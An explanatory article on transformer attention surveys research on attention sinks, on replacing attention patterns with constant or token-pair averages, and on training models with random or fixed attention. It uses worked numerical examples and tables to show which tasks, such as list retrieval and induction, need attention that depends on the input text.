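Engram's table returns the same vector whenever the same few tokens occur, and many ordinary attention heads are almost as predictable. Researchers have tested how much it matters that attention patterns can vary with the text by replacing trained patterns with averages and by training models with fixed random patterns. A model with fixed random patterns can judge the sentiment of a review as well as a normal model can, but it fails almost completely at finding an item in a list.

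### Heads that ignore content

A previous-token head attends one position back whatever the tokens are, so a fixed matrix could replace its attention pattern. The head's output would still vary with the token it copies.

Many more heads put most of their attention on a sink, usually the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much attention the last token of a 4,096-token text gives to the first. Averaged over 256 texts, the share was often more than half, except in the two lowest layers. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was at least 0.8. These made up 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

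A head that attends to the first token by default can still respond to particular inputs, so we can't conclude that most heads in the largest model do nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the first token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

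Suppose the first token's value is (0.1, 0) and the apostrophe's is (0, 5). With attention weights of 0.98 and 0.02, the head adds about (0.1, 0.1), which is close to zero. With the weights reversed, it adds about (0, 4.9). A head like this may attend mostly to the first token in nearly every sentence, but the exceptions depend on the text, and averaging the head's attention pattern over many texts would obscure them.

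### Why the first token?

Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Putting it on a token with a short value vector, for example, adds little to the head's output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* how the first token comes to play this role in Llama and Qwen models.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the rest of the text has no effect on its representation.
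2. One or two early layers, usually MLP layers, write enormous numbers into a few entries of this representation. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered this at the first position. The same tokens rarely did so elsewhere.
3. The normalisation before the next layer divides the representation by its length, which makes all the other entries tiny.
4. The resulting key is nearly the same in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match the others.

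For example, (3000, 1, 2) and (3000, 4, −1) differ in two entries, but scaled to length 1 they become (1.000, 0.000, 0.001) and (1.000, 0.001, 0.000), so a head computes nearly the same key from both. The first token's key therefore works much like a trained parameter. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) similarly describes the first token as a bias, and reports that its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The key attracts attention through its direction rather than its length.

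Researchers disagree about whether sinks require the enormous numbers known as massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from massive activations and not from the softmax. But when Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalisation after each layer, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they instead replaced the usual normalisation, the largest activation was only 153 and the share of sinks rose to 61.0%. Massive activations may well produce the sinks in many existing models, but these experiments show that training can also produce sinks without them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) also concludes, from clamping the relevant entries in trained models, that the causal link depends on the architecture.

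Researchers agree more that sinks are a way to switch heads off. Sun and colleagues added a gate that could scale down a head's output, much as Engram's gate scales down a retrieved vector. When the gate depended on the current representation, sinks almost disappeared and the model's predictions were hardly worse, but strong sinks remained when it depended only on the position or on the token's embedding. Sinks are apparently less necessary when a model has another way to switch off a head in a particular context.

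Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks also help keep representations distinct. Each attention layer averages information from several positions, so many layers could make all the representations alike. Heads that attend to a sink do less of this mixing. In small models trained on the same total number of tokens, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common with longer texts, as this explanation predicts.

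Their test on Gemma 7B is harder to interpret. When they changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text. But removing this token can do other damage. In one of their own small models, trained with the token always first, removing it eliminated the attention sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

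### Replacing patterns with averages

In 2022, Hassid and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of BERT and two later models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with constant averages, testing two sizes of each model. All three are encoders, which do not generate text.

Hassid and colleagues replaced the attention weights in trained models with constants. For each head, they averaged the attention weight between each pair of positions over many texts. If the attention weight from position 5 to position 4 was 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 in three texts, the head then used 0.7 for every text. They left the models' parameters unchanged and trained small classifiers on the representations. Replacing the attention weights in every head lowered scores on six tasks by an average of 8% relative to normal attention. Replacing them in only the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on the input had little effect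 and sometimes raised scores.

This may be because tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours in about 90% of the averages, and about 40% of the averages put most of the weight on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text in these models.

The 8% figure is hard to judge without knowing how well the classifiers do with no attention at all. Hassid and colleagues also tested this by making each token attend only to itself. The table shows the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of attention's benefit that the averages preserved.

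| Task | Normal attention | Averages | Each token attends to itself | Benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical or not | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 63% |
| Same meaning or not | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 40% |

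Constant averages preserved nearly all of attention's benefit for labelling individual words, but less than half for comparing two sentences. The percentages are rough, especially for the paraphrase task, where the scores are close together. They may also be too high, because cutting off all exchange between tokens probably disturbs a trained model in other ways, which makes attention's benefit look larger.

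Models with better original scores lost more when their patterns were replaced by averages, so today's much stronger models might lose more than 8%. The models also lost more on filling in missing words, the task they had been trained on. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, because ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different task, lost less than half as much. But ELECTRA was already much worse at filling in words, so it had less to lose. The larger loss may instead occur because predicting words requires more input-dependent attention than classifying texts.

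### Training with fixed patterns

A model trained from the start with a fixed attention pattern can adapt its other parameters to that pattern. Besides the fixed-mixing text models by Liu and colleagues and by Lee-Thorp and colleagues, several studies have tried this within the transformer itself. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) summarises three of them. Tay and colleagues (2021) used learned or random patterns that did not compare tokens, and found the results competitive. Raganato and colleagues (2020) fixed all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation system without losing quality. You and colleagues (2020) replaced self-attention with fixed bell curves with little loss of quality, but had more trouble replacing the attention from the translation to the source sentence.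 That makes sense, because the source word that matters next depends on the word order of both languages.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) separates whether attention depends on the text from whether W_Q and W_K are trained. Most earlier experiments had changed both together. In one model, MixiT, each layer mixes positions with a random matrix that stays the same for every text and throughout training. In another, Frozen-QK, W_Q and W_K keep their random starting values, but the model still computes queries, keys and attention patterns from the text. All other parameters in both models are trainable.

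| Task | Standard transformer | Random query and key weights (Frozen-QK) | Random fixed pattern (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a list | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Repeated induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Log perplexity, Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
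| Log perplexity, educational web text (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads between 1 and 30 random key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value. Picking a value from the list at random would be right about 13% of the time, so the fixed pattern's 11.24% accuracy is no evidence of retrieval. The matching pair can be anywhere in the list, so a fixed pattern can't reliably direct attention to it.

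In ten-digit addition, by contrast, the digits that belong together are always the same distance apart. Even a random mixture can preserve information about which digit stood where, and the trained MLP layers can learn to use it. Judging sentiment requires even less, because a model can often classify a review from the words it contains without linking particular words to one another.

Ordinary text lies between these extremes. If the logarithms are natural, the results for educational web text correspond to perplexities of about 21 for the standard transformer, 24 for Frozen-QK and 59 for MixiT. MixiT's fixed attention pattern is a serious handicap, but the model still learns a great deal about language.

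### Random query and key weights can still support induction

Frozen-QK can succeed with a random W_QK, even though the QK circuit determines where a head attends, because attention scores also depend on the representations. Training can adjust the embeddings and the earlier layers until the random W_QK gives high scores to the right positions. One trained Frozen-QK model formed the usual two-layer induction circuit in this way.

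In these experiments, retrieval therefore needed an attention pattern that depended on the text, but it did not need learned query and key weights. Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with random query and key weights can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded range of inputs. Like other theorems of this kind, this one does not guarantee that a model of practical size will learn the function. Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists got longer.

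Dong and colleagues trained the models to memorise 262,144 random associations of 9 bits each, to compare how much they can store in their parameters. The standard transformer stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter, Frozen-QK 2.25 and MixiT 2.18. A model with frozen MLP layers and normal attention stored only 1.13. (These figures are from the paper's table and agree with its accuracies and parameter counts. The paper's prose swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and the model with frozen MLP layers.) Making the attention pattern independent of the text therefore reduced storage only slightly more than freezing the query and key weights did. Unlike retrieval, which depended on the attention pattern, storage depended much more on the MLP layers.

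### An average for each pair of tokens

Hassid and colleagues' averages depend only on position, so they cannot represent a head's preference for particular words. Adler and colleagues instead compute an average for each head and each pair of tokens, such as how much attention "was" gives to "October" when both are in the text. These averages resemble the token tables of a one-layer model, but they come from observing the head on about two million tokens of text, and they can describe heads in any layer.

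To predict a head's output on a particular text, they look up these averages for its tokens and rescale them to add up to one. They then use them as weights to average the tokens' typical values. They call this prediction a mean field, a term from physics for the average effect of many varying influences.

For example, suppose the current token usually gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.1, and the text contains only these two. The rescaled weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If A's typical value is (4, 0) and B's is (0, 4), the predicted output is (3, 1), regardless of the order of A and B.

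Now suppose that in this text the head actually gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75, and that earlier layers have changed B's value to (0, 8). The actual output is (1, 6), which differs from the prediction by (−2, 5). This difference has two parts:

- Unusual attention: (0.25 − 0.75) × (4, 0) + (0.75 − 0.25) × (0, 8) = (−2, 4)
- Contextualised values: 0.25 × [(0, 8) − (0, 4)] = (0, 1)

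Adler and colleagues measure the total deviation as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the actual and the predicted output, which is about 0.53 in the example.

A related average, taken over a whole collection of texts, predicts how a token's average representation changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2 small, the predicted and actual averages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.80 when each token passed through the model without any context. The prediction describes average behaviour well but gives little information about what the model does in any single text, where deviations from the average matter.

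### When does attention become more than an average?

Adler and colleagues used the prediction for individual texts to follow three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, through training. At 19 points during training, they replaced the heads' outputs with the mean-field predictions and measured the change in loss on 100,000 tokens.

For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, while training lowered the loss by more than 3 nats. The replacement's effect on the loss began to grow between steps 100 and 200, and it rose sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. This increase came after the same amount of training data in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest.

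The early result is not very surprising, because the heads had barely learned to attend to anything in particular. At the start of training, a head's typical attention to different tokens varied by a factor of only about 1.5, roughly what random parameters would produce, compared with more than 20 by the end. Nearly even attention is easy to replace with an average. The models' early progress came from their embeddings, value weights and MLP layers.

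The later result is more informative about trained models. At the end of training, the larger models had a lower loss than the smaller ones with normal attention, but all three models had a similar loss with the mean-field replacement. The larger models' advantage therefore depended on computation that the average leaves out. This agrees with Hassid and colleagues' finding that better models lose more performance when input-dependent attention is replaced.

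Which heads deviated most also changed during training. In the smallest model, a head's deviation did not correlate significantly with its induction score for the first 256 steps. The correlation rose to 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed. It then fell somewhat, which Adler and colleagues attribute to other heads forming that also depend on context.

### Four kinds of text

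Adler and colleagues then compared four kinds of prompt in the fully trained GPT-2 small. The induction prompts contained 12 random tokens followed by part of the same sequence. The few-shot prompts gave five examples of a task, such as finding antonyms. The natural prompts came from web pages, and the random prompts stopped before any repetition began. The last column gives the results when the researchers kept normal attention but shuffled the preceding tokens.

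| Prompt | Deviation | From unusual attention | From contextualised values | Change in loss with mean field (nats) | Change in loss after shuffling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | +9.19 | +7.09 |
| Few-shot | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | +9.90 | +5.86 |
| Natural | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | +2.36 | +2.53 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 | +0.20 |

An increase of 9.19 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 10,000, so induction essentially stops working. On natural text, the increase of 2.36 nats divides it by about 11. Shuffling the preceding tokens has about the same effect, which is consistent with the mean field reflecting which tokens are present but not their order.

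On random text, the replacement improved the predictions slightly. There was no pattern to find, so the model's normal search for one could only make its predictions worse. This did not hold for the larger Gemma-2-2B, whose loss on random text rose by 2.00 nats, nearly as much as the 2.36 on natural text. The replacement can therefore do harm even when the context contains nothing useful. Still, Gemma's loss rose much more on induction and few-shot prompts, by 14.01 and 18.02 nats, which is clear evidence that those tasks need more than the average.

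The deviation alone is a poor measure of useful work. In GPT-2, it was just as high for random text as for natural text, because random sequences are unlike the texts used to compute the averages. A high deviation also doesn't show that a head is part of in-context learning. When Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by a version of this measure, the top twenty included three induction heads and five name-mover or backup name-mover heads, but the three highest-ranked heads mainly carried information about absolute position.

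### What each substitute can reproduce

Attention may depend on the text even when replacing it with the mean field causes only a small loss. The mean field assigns weights only to tokens that are present, so it still changes when a word changes, but it discards the tokens' order and any relation particular to that text. An average by position keeps order but is the same for every text, so the two substitutes fail on different heads.

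| Head | Average by position | Average by pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Reproduces the pattern | Cannot tell which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Cannot tell where the copies are | Reproduces most of the pattern |
| Induction | Fails | Fails |

Previous-token heads nevertheless ranked near the bottom in Adler and colleagues' ranking, where a low rank suggests that a head is predictable. The ranking averages each head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction, so errors in individual texts cancel out. A low rank is therefore not evidence that the mean field could replace the head in a particular text.

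Less predictable heads can also need predictable ones. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, and name-mover heads rely on duplicate-token heads. Adler and colleagues suggest that early heads typically apply the same simple rule at every position, before the model has computed what it will need, and that later heads use the results to retrieve specific information. Counting the heads with fixed patterns would underestimate how much of the model's behaviour depends on the text, because a text-dependent head may need several fixed ones.

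The Pythia experiment replaced attention only at the 1,000 most common tokens, which account for 65% of positions, and let the model compute its usual attention everywhere else. Rare names and unusual words, where copying from the text should help most, were often among the tokens left out. The measured loss would therefore probably be higher if all attention were replaced. The timing of the change during training seems more reliable, since it stayed the same with 2,000 tokens and with 4,000, which cover 80% of positions.

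The choice of test matters even more. If a substitute raised the loss by 9.19 nats on the 5% of tokens that required induction and left it unchanged elsewhere, the average loss would rise by only 0.46 nats. A retrieval test would show a total failure, but a sentiment test might not detect the damage at all. So no single percentage describes how much of a model's attention depends on the input.

A stricter test would replace each head's attention with an average taken by both token and distance. This average could reproduce both previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads, so the remaining loss would better measure what the model computes from relations in the text.
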